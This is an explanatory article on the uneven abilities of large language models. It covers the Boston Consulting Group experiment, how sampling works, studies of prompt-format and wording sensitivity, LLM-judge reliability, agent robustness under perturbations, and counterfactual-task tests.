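# The jagged frontier of large language models: sensitivity to prompts, the limits of benchmarks, and the evidence on world models

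## What the jagged frontier is

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use these models to answer questions, write code and draft reports, but the models do some of these jobs far better than others. The *jagged frontier* is the boundary between the tasks a model does well and those it does badly. It is called jagged because it does not follow human ideas of difficulty, so two tasks that look equally hard to a professional can lie on opposite sides of it.

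A study of management consultants popularised the phrase. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues released *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* in 2023 and published the peer-reviewed version in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The paper describes two randomised trials with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in the spring of 2023. Each consultant first did a comparable task unaided, as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (an OpenAI model, the most capable at the time), or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to instruct it.

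About half of the consultants (385) had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch in 18 steps, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders also marked their answers higher, by 38% for those with GPT-4 alone and 42.5% for those who also had the instruction. The often-repeated "40% better" comes from these marks, but Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the journal version, puts the gain at about 32%. When the researchers had GPT-4 grade the same answers, the gain shrank to between 17% and 19%, partly because GPT-4 marked the consultants who had worked without it more generously than the human graders did.

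The other 373 consultants had to tell the head of a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that reversed the conclusion the spreadsheet suggested. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants named the right brand. The share fell to 70.6% with GPT-4 and to 60.0% with GPT-4 plus the instruction. The consultants with AI also finished sooner, and graders gave their written recommendations higher marks for quality. This was true even of consultants who had picked the wrong brand, so a reader would have had less reason to suspect a mistake.

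The researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would fail it, so the average loss of 19 percentage points does not estimate how often AI harms professional work. They started from the kind of case the firm uses in job interviews and went through several versions. The trial does show that such tasks exist close to ordinary consulting work, and that skilled people with a bonus partly at stake did not reliably recognize one. The claim that the two tasks were similarly hard rests on the designers' judgement, since graders scored the shoe project on a scale while the brand case had a right answer. All these scores measure how people performed with a model, not how accurate the model was alone. GPT-4 has long been superseded, so the percentages do not describe current models.

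The related phrase "jagged intelligence" refers to the model alone. In *Phrase*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traced it to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In July 2024 Karpathy used it to describe how the best models could solve complex mathematical problems but also get "very dumb" ones wrong. His example was a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, replied within minutes with a link to the paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the term before.

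### Three claims in one phrase

Writers have since used the word even more broadly. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists uses that include larger models doing worse than smaller ones on some tests, and models becoming less accurate when they use more computation on a question. In most discussions, though, the phrase combines three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false: that performance is uneven across tasks, that it is unstable across different ways of asking for the same thing, and that it is hard to predict.

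Unevenness alone is not strange. A pocket calculator does arithmetic well and nothing else, and nobody finds it unstable or surprising. Some of the unevenness in language models is just as predictable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, cites an evaluation in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Anyone who knew how little Ethiopian text the models had learned from could have guessed which score would be lower.

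A model is unstable when its performance on a task depends on how the task is worded. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks why a model that has mastered advanced mathematics sometimes fails at elementary-school problems. She separately asks why it can answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another. A model could have this second problem even if it performed equally well in every subject. For example, it might answer 80% of the questions in each subject correctly, with the phrasing determining which 80%.

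How predictable a model is depends on its users as well as on the model. On one explanation, from *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), people judge what a system can do by analogy with other people, and the analogy fails because the machine lacks the processes behind human performance. A model could give the same answer to every rewording of a question, and do equally well on average in every field, and its users might still not know which questions it would get wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, treats this as a problem in its own right, because a model that is very good on average is hard to use well if nobody can tell where it is reliable.

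The consultant experiment is good evidence of unevenness but weaker evidence of unpredictability, because it shows only that many consultants failed to spot one deliberately set trap. It offers almost no evidence of instability, since the researchers did not compare different wordings of the same request. Consultants who had been trained in prompting did worse on the brand case than those who had not, perhaps partly because of how they phrased their requests. But they may simply have relied on GPT-4 more. The same training led people to paste in more of GPT-4's text on the shoe project.

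The distinction matters in practice because someone deciding which jobs to give a model needs to know about unevenness, while someone reporting a result from a single wording needs to know about instability, which they can measure by trying other wordings. If performance is hard to predict, knowing about both is not enough, and the user has to check the model's output on the actual task.

AI models are now far more capable than GPT-4, but their abilities are still uneven. They have proved major open conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof was still unsettling the industry when Kahn (2026) wrote about it in late November in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. As recently as February, Bengio and colleagues had listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the things AI could not do. That was out of date within the year, but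 their description of capabilities as "jagged" has held up better. For the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested publicly available models on work relevant to AI research. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). OpenAI's agents, which are models set up to carry out work with software tools, complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI subtitled its *Research acceleration* (2026) "The jagged frontier".

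However, the kind of failure has changed. Mollick (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the weak spots of Anthropic's newest model were no longer simple errors. He asked it to rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, the next was a children's game, and the model noticed neither problem until he pointed it out. He was unsure how much of this was the model's weakness and how much was his own failure to specify what he wanted. People who have used only free or older models tend to have a different picture. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy thinks much of the disagreement about AI progress arises because one group judges by the silly mistakes of outdated models and another by the latest models.

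### How a language model produces text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or word fragments that it reads and predicts as single units. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains the idea with a small language for describing the sliding puzzle in which a player arranges 15 numbered tiles on a four-by-four grid. The language has 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop that marks the puzzle as solved. A "sentence" begins with 16 tokens that give the starting position, and each token after that names the next tile to move. A model that has learned to predict the next token in these sentences is therefore predicting the next move, although nobody has told it that there is a grid or that tiles slide.

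Models of ordinary language do the same with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the *temperature*. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the whole calculation with the longer text. This drawing is called *sampling*. Suppose only two tokens are in contention and one scores a single point higher than the other. At a temperature of 1 the program picks the favourite 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88% of the time and at 2 only 62%, while near zero it takes the favourite practically always.

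The same input can therefore produce different answers on different runs. An investigator who rewords a question and gets a new answer has to rule out that the old wording would also have produced it on a second try. The investigator can lower the temperature, or ask each version many times and compare how often each answer appears.

The scores depend on the network's *weights*, the strengths of the connections between its units, which developers set in two broad stages. In *pre-training*, the network predicts tokens in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each wrong prediction to make the right token more probable. *Post-training* then turns the model into a usable assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences or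 from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Such checks are easy to build for code and mathematics but hard for taste or strategy, which probably explains a good part of the pattern of late 2026, in which models are ahead on proofs and behind on judgement. MIT Technology Review makes a similar connection in the report that Newsroom America summarises.

Many current systems are also *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. The steps help because they become part of the text the model uses to predict what comes next. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "a sugar cube" and gave a line-by-line justification. A reasoning model listed a pencil,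 coffee beans and a candle as candidates, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The extra steps take computing time and can wander or repeat without making progress.

### Prompts and benchmarks

The *prompt* is the whole text a model receives before it starts to write. It includes the user's question, any instructions, worked examples and documents, and the layout, such as the order of the parts, the line breaks and the labels on multiple-choice options. Users usually can't see all of it. In the 2023 experiment, for example, the software added a standard set of instructions to the consultants' requests. The network receives the prompt as a single sequence of tokens, with no separate channel that marks some of them as the question and others as formatting.

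A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models on the same questions. In the simplest case, the items are multiple-choice questions and the score is *accuracy*, the percentage the model gets right. Even then, the testers have to decide how to phrase the questions and how to identify the answer in the model's reply. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published method of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, therefore specifies prompt templates and a pattern-matching rule that extracts the chosen letter from the reply. For some tests with free-form answers, a second language model, called an *LLM judge*, decides whether the reply matches the reference answer. A benchmark score therefore depends on the prompt and the marking method as well as the model.

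Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. By early 2026, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a widely used set of undergraduate-level exams, so it can no longer be used to tell them apart. Artificial Analysis now lists both a harder version of MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests.

A single average score can hide a lot of unevenness. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on 615 questions drawn from business cases, a fair modern counterpart to the consultants' tasks. Average scores ranged from 70.9% on identifying business opportunities to the maximum on well-defined explanation and calculation. Open-ended advice that depended on the details of a case was among the hardest work. The models did not all fail on the same questions, so taking the best of the three answers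 to each question gives a score of 92.8%, which is 4.5 percentage points higher than the strongest model's own score.

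## How much answers change with format and wording

The consultant experiment did not show whether GPT-4 would have given different advice if the consultants had worded their requests differently. To test for this effect, called *prompt sensitivity*, researchers change only the prompt, keep the task and its correct answer fixed, and measure how many answers change or how far accuracy moves. Each deliberate small change is called a *perturbation*. Published estimates of the effect range from less than one percentage point to 76. Much of that range comes from differences between models and between perturbations, but some comes from how the researchers marked the answers, and they disagree about how much.

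### Equivalent layouts

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, started with changes that most users would not notice making. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt layouts. Each layout consists of fields, and each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. The rules can change the separator, the capitals in the label, the characters between fields, and the numbering of multiple-choice options (letters or Roman numerals, in round or square brackets), but not the words of the label. For example, the grammar treats a prompt with the labels "Passage" and "Answer" and two vertical bars between the fields as equivalent to one with the labels in capitals and a line break instead of the bars. Extra rules exclude layouts that nobody would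 write, such as one with a line break after every label but none between the fields.

There are far too many layouts to test them all, and running even a few hundred on every question would be expensive. The researchers therefore draw a random sample of layouts and use an algorithm, FormatSpread, to divide a fixed number of model calls among them. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy of each layout. At each step it draws one value from every distribution, picks the layout with the highest draw, runs that layout on a small batch of new questions and updates its distribution with the results. Layouts that look good therefore get more questions. The second half of the budget goes on finding the worst layout in the same way, with the lowest draw in place of the highest. The result is the *spread*:

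$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

where $m(p_i)$ is the model's accuracy on the task with layout $p_i$. If the best layout gives 82% and the worst gives 74%, the spread is eight points.

Sclar and colleagues ran this test on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with the models of 2023. Their prompts included a few worked examples, which they kept the same and in the same order across layouts. With only ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and on a fifth of the tasks it was at least 15 points for every version of Meta's LLaMA 2. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Spreads were still wide for larger models, models given more worked examples, and models with *instruction tuning*, which is post-training on requests paired with good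 replies.

Later papers tend to quote the spread of 76, but it describes one model on its worst task. Trying more layouts can also widen the spread but never narrow it, because the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The ten-layout figures are therefore lower bounds and aren't directly comparable with the figures for 320 layouts.

The finding that matters most in practice is that a prompt's layout can change which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a second layout about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so two researchers using different layouts could each have found a significant advantage for a different model. Agreeing on a single good layout would not solve this, because the layouts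 that suited one model often did not suit another.

### Option order and the case for many prompts

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can also change a model's accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies that found this effect, including *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta and colleagues, 2024).

An order effect can come from an option's position or its label. The first option is usually also labelled A, so a tester who only shuffles the contents can't tell whether the model favours the first position or the letter A. Changing the labels but not the order separates the two effects. Labels can matter a great deal under some scoring methods. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Flaw or Artifact?* that replacing letters with numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a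 set of school science questions.

Position also matters when a model compares two texts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, with the answers in random order. GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer more than half the time on 21 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance.

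The simple remedy is to present every pair in both orders. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, *JudgeSense*, in which the right answer always came first, so a model that replied "A" to everything would have scored 100%. In the new version the right answer comes first exactly half the time, and the same model would score 50%.

Nobody can test every wording of an instruction, so the usual proposal is to average over a sample of wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *State of What Art?*, after a large study in which accuracy differed significantly between versions of the same prompt. If a model's accuracy varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of four points, a score from one prompt will typically miss the model's average by about four points. The mean over 16 independently chosen prompts will typically miss it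 by about one, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. However, running 16 prompts takes 16 times as much computation as running one. PromptEval, a method from Polo and colleagues (2024), reduces the computation by estimating how accuracy is distributed across prompts.

An average across prompts suits a model whose many users will each phrase things their own way, but a company that will use one fixed prompt needs the score for that prompt. Cao and colleagues (2024) argue for reporting the score on the worst prompt, which gives a lower bound on performance across the prompts tested.

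### Brittlebench

Most of the early studies covered small open models, so it was reasonable to hope that the problem would go away as models improved. Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested that hope on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six *open-weight* models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks that cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic, and they sorted their perturbations into four groups:

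- Word-level changes include typos, deleted function words such as "of" and "to", extra spaces, and words split in two or run together.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona for the model, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, change the vocabulary, the grammar or anything else that leaves the meaning intact.

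Some of these changes are harsh. For example, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo by default. To check that the questions still had the same answers, three experts examined samples of the riskiest changes, and GPT-5 examined 2,400 more. GPT-5 found only five cases in which a change had destroyed something essential, such as a relation between two quantities. These checks show that the information is still there, but not that a person would read the damaged text as easily as the original.

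The table shows each model's accuracy on the clean prompts and the largest drop, in percentage points, within each group. Both are averaged over the six benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
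| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damage to the words reduced every model's performance by a similar amount, whatever its size. Padding harmed the open models much more than Claude and GPT-5. Paraphrases had little effect except on GPT-5, though they raised the accuracy of the two Llama 3.1 models by roughly two to three points, possibly because GPT-4o's rewording made the questions more standard and so easier. The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, is the effect of a few quotation marks on the smallest Llama model.

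Perturbations also compound. On MMLU, some pairs of perturbations lowered Qwen3 8B's score by up to 45 points, and reversing the order of a pair could give a quite different result. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied the split words into its code and the programs no longer ran. It's debatable whether this test preserves the task, since a program has to use the names in its instructions exactly as written.

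A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Claude and GPT-5 were not part of this comparison. The figure includes cases where only two adjacent models swapped places, so the *rank correlation* is a better guide to how much the ranking changed. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Among six models, swapping one adjacent pair gives 0.94. The average correlation was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos (about the same as swapping three separate pairs), and only 0.63 for line breaks at the ends of the prompt.

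#### Splitting the variance

A drop in average accuracy can understate instability, because some answers may change from wrong to right while others go the other way. Romanou and colleagues therefore also look at single questions. For each question $i$, let $r_i$ be the share of wordings for which the model answers correctly. If every reply scores 1 or 0, the total variance of the scores splits exactly into two parts:

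$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(r_i)}_{\text{item part}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_i\big[r_i(1-r_i)\big]}_{\text{prompt part}}$$

The item part is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong, and the prompt part is large when it gets the same question right with some prompts and wrong with others. *Brittleness*, in this paper's narrow sense, is the prompt part divided by the total.

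Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four wordings, and the shares of correct answers are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Its overall accuracy is 0.625, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. Only the third question's result depends on the wording. Its variance across wordings is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and averaging over the four questions gives a prompt part of 0.0625. Brittleness is the prompt part's share of the total variance, 0.0625 / 0.234, or 27%. The remaining variance, 0.172, is the item part, which comes from differences between questions.

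By this measure, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in Claude and GPT-5. But because brittleness is a ratio, it can rise when a model gets better. If the model in the example learned to answer the fourth question under every wording, its correct rates would be 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The prompt part would still be 0.0625, but the total would fall to 0.109, so brittleness would rise to 57%. This helps explain why MMLU, on which many models now do well, was among the most brittle benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, not to a flaw in the test.

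The researchers also ran each prompt only once, and identical prompts can produce different answers. They therefore can't distinguish a question that a model gets right half the time by luck from one that depends on the wording, so the prompt part is an upper bound. They ran Claude at a temperature of zero, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, as many evaluators do to save money, so its results are little evidence of how it behaves with more reasoning.

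The drops in the table are also the largest in each group. Choosing the largest of several noisy numbers tends to overstate the effect, and the word-level group has six to choose from while the others have three. Averaged over all six kinds of word-level damage, Claude lost 3.2 points rather than 6.5, and GPT-5 lost 5.5 rather than 9.3. The effect also varied a lot between benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's word-level drop runs from 4 to 17 points.

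When Romanou and colleagues had Claude write out its reasoning, the loss from the most damaging word-level changes fell only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4. The changes also made the reasoning worse, as judged by GPT-5, which may be why writing it out helped so little.

### Unstable answers or rigid marking

A model's score can change even when it picks the same option. Suppose the right option is B, and the model replies, "The second option is correct." A program that searches for the letter B will mark this wrong. If a different wording of the prompt leads the model to reply with just "B", the program will mark it right.

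Another common method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the candidate answers, without reading a reply, and treats the most probable as its choice. If the model would have begun its reply with some other word, all the candidates are unlikely, and a change of layout can easily reorder them. The main FormatSpread figures use this method. The spreads were even larger when Sclar and colleagues instead checked the start of the model's written reply, but that is also a rigid way to mark answers.

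Hua and colleagues argue that marking of this kind produces much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small, with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and how options were labelled. They marked the same benchmarks once by the conventional method, using either probabilities or a program that extracts the answer, and once with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, that had the correct answers.

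On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional marking. With the judge, it stayed around 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional marking program could already recognise equivalent expressions, and the judge made almost no difference (the correlation was 0.96 either way). The variation therefore comes from marking that rejects correct answers, which a good program can avoid as well as a judge can.

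The improvement was smaller on GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Adding three stronger models raised it to 0.90, but models far apart in ability are easy to rank consistently.

Human annotators also checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions overall and 52% of those in GPQA. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but on about a quarter of the questions, and nearly half of those in GPQA, the model was correct under some templates and incorrect under others. Average accuracy hardly changes when these differences cancel out. A stable average is good enough for ranking models, but a researcher who uses the individual answers as data, for example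 as labels in a regression, needs those to be stable too.

Some of the *Brittlebench* figures fit the objection well. Romanou and colleagues counted an answer only if the model put it inside a specified tag. With worked examples and quotation marks in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing on a four-option question. Misunderstanding the questions would not produce a score that low, so many of its replies probably contained no readable answer. Claude's clean score, three points below the much smaller Qwen3 32B's, also looks too low. In the separate analysis of reasoning, which excluded questions with unreadable answers, Claude scored 92.0% without written steps. Part of the gap between Claude's two scores may arise because that analysis pooled the questions instead of averaging the six benchmarks, which gives larger benchmarks more weight.

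But the objection does not explain every loss. Damaged words still lowered scores by 2.8 points when the analysis left out unreadable answers, so a missing tag cannot have caused that loss. Hua and colleagues did not test typos or padding, which caused the biggest losses in *Brittlebench*. The two teams' results are closer on paraphrases, which both tested. Without worked examples in the prompt, no model in *Brittlebench* apart from GPT-5 lost more than 1.2 points on paraphrases, although with examples Llama 3.1 70B lost about four and Qwen3 8B about three.

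In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 variants of increasing severity and graded the answers with a lenient program that falls back on the last number in the reply. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never fell below 80% of their accuracy on the original problems when faced with paraphrases, typos, format changes or irrelevant additions. That threshold is loose, but o4-mini scored 98.0% on the original problems and between 96.5% and 98.9% under paraphrase, noise and format changes, even with the heaviest changes given the most weight. The small phi4-mini dropped from 72% to 47% on noisy text. Both stronger models lost accuracy when the prompt contained instructions that contradicted the task, but such instructions change the request as well as the wording.

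### Judges are sensitive too

When a language model marks the answers, its marks may also change with the format and wording of its prompt. Hua and colleagues swapped one judge model for another on ARC-Challenge and got nearly identical scores, but they did not reword the judge's instructions.

Bellibatlu and colleagues did exactly that with 25 judges. Their 880 items cover four jobs: deciding whether a statement is true, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. Each item comes with two versions of the instruction. One version might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". The judge sees each version twice, which shows how often it disagrees with itself on identical text. The cost of rewording is then

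$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement across identical repeats}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction stayed the same and 79.2% of the time when it changed, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. This design separates the effect of wording from random variation, which *Brittlebench* could not do. However, a judge that often contradicts itself can look insensitive to wording because its agreement is already low and has little room to fall. The researchers therefore set aside any result where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

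The average loss was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for preference between responses and 3.4 for relevance. Most of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to shift its answer. The loss fell to 7.4 points when the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. After the researchers allowed for this, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above two points, which they had set as the smallest loss that matters. They chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results. They also had no independent check that the paired instructions were equivalent, so some of the loss may reflect small differences in meaning.

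Yagubyan found that switching to an equivalent template changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. This is less serious than it sounds because the test covered only ten questions and two judges, so 25% is about five cases. The pairs of answers were also deliberately close in quality, and when a judge is nearly split on a pair, a majority of 20 votes can change by chance.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) say in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that an LLM judge should tolerate typos, line breaks and synonyms, but that a thoroughly rewritten prompt is in effect a new measuring instrument and needs its own reliability test. On that view, a big change in the judge's scores after a full rewrite is no more surprising than a student getting different marks on two different exams.

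These results are consistent with those of Hua and colleagues, whose judge had the correct answer and only had to decide whether a reply matched it, which leaves little room for interpretation. They showed that this kind of marking removes most of the variation in average accuracy between templates, at least on easier benchmarks. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu and colleagues showed that judges without a reference answer change some verdicts when the instruction changes, especially when they give ratings. An evaluator with an answer key can therefore rely on a judge with some confidence, while one who asks a model to rate essays or summaries should try several wordings and report how far the ratings move. To connect the two findings, a study would have to reword the instructions of a judge that has the answer key.

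### Models and agents of 2026

*JudgeSense* includes several recent judges, and they are not uniformly steadier. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 1.6 points on factual accuracy and 6.2 on coherence, while Claude Opus 4.7 lost 3.0 and 18.0. The much older Llama 3 8B lost 11.4 and 33.2. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, however, a fourfold increase in size brought no consistent gain.

Agents have a harder task because they work through many steps, and misreading one step can cause errors in the next. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, in which later turns depend on earlier results. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with and without a perturbation, and ran every condition three times. A solution counted as correct only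 if both the human assessors and an LLM judge considered the final answer and the reasoning sound.

Two of their 13 perturbations come close to rewording. One replaces scientific terms with equivalent ones, and the other changes the units or scale of a quantity. Replacing terms lowered scores by an average of 3.4 points when the change came early in the task and 9.6 points when it came late. For changes of units or scale, the loss was 3.7 points early and 10.9 points late. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late change leaves fewer chances to notice and correct a mistake. These losses are larger than those from paraphrases for most models in *Brittlebench*, even though Lyu and colleagues tested newer models. The comparison is rough, since a change of units also requires a conversion and their marking is stricter.

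The other perturbations mostly change the content. They omit a condition, alter the data, introduce a false premise or suggest a bad method, so they test whether an agent notices that something is wrong. Misleading steps in the reasoning lowered scores by 50.7 points on average, and faulty evidence lowered them by 21.7. But faulty evidence reduced the share of turns that advanced the task by only 1.2 points, so a user watching the agent work would have seen little sign of trouble.

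Accuracy on the clean tasks predicted these losses poorly. In the false-premise test, GPT-5.6 fell from 96.4% on the clean tasks to 65.4% with the false premise added, while Claude Opus 5 fell only from 89.1% to 72.2%. Claude Opus 5 was also the LLM judge and might have favoured its own work, but it was not told which model's work it was marking, and the human assessors had to agree with it.

The timing of the failures depended on the perturbation. Failures from unfamiliar terms appeared in the same turn 94% of the time, while 74% of failures from bad citations appeared at least two turns later. Once an error had spread beyond its first turn, the agent recovered from it by the end of the task in 17.1% of cases.

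## When a small change to the problem defeats a model

Some tests change a problem's answer but not the method for finding it, whereas adding a typo or a line break changes neither. Someone who can work out the price of 24 erasers can work out the price of 31, and a programmer who can follow a language that counts list positions from zero can follow one that counts from one. A model that solves the original problem but fails the altered version may have memorised the original, or learned a procedure that works only in the familiar case. But the altered version may just be harder, and much of the argument over these tests is about how to tell which explanation is right.

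### Changing the rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a rule in each of 11 tasks and called the altered versions *counterfactual tasks*. They write a task as $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the set of conditions that hold. An ordinary benchmark varies $x$ and keeps $w$ fixed, whereas this one varies $w$. In arithmetic, for instance, $w$ is the number base. The sum 46 + 35 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, where carrying starts at nine instead of ten. A model with a general method for addition should do about as well in either base, if the two are equally hard.

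A model could also fail because it ignored the new rule. To check for this, the researchers asked a much easier question that depended on the same rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on six of the tasks when prompted to reason step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule (%) | Changed rule (%) | Easy check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
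| Predicting what a Python program returns | Lists count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Directions turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | New rule for the number of symbols | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

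GPT-4 usually understood the new rule but still lost much of its accuracy. On chess, its accuracy fell almost to the 50% that guessing would give.

The size of the loss depended partly on how common the changed rule was. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which programmers use, but only 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Base 16 needs six extra digits, so if only difficulty mattered, GPT-4 should have scored lower there than in base 11. This looks like an effect of memory, and *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) builds a wider explanation on such frequency effects. But base 16 lost its advantage over base 9 with four-digit numbers, where accuracy was 9.1% in base 16 and 14.6% in base 9.

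Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, and its accuracy in base 8 reached 99.9%. Wu and colleagues stress the gap that remained, but it seems at least as important that most of the original gap closed without any change to the model's weights, since memorised base-10 sums would be little use in base 9. The researchers don't treat reasoning and reciting as mutually exclusive. Models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the changed ones too, which suggests that some of the skill carries over.

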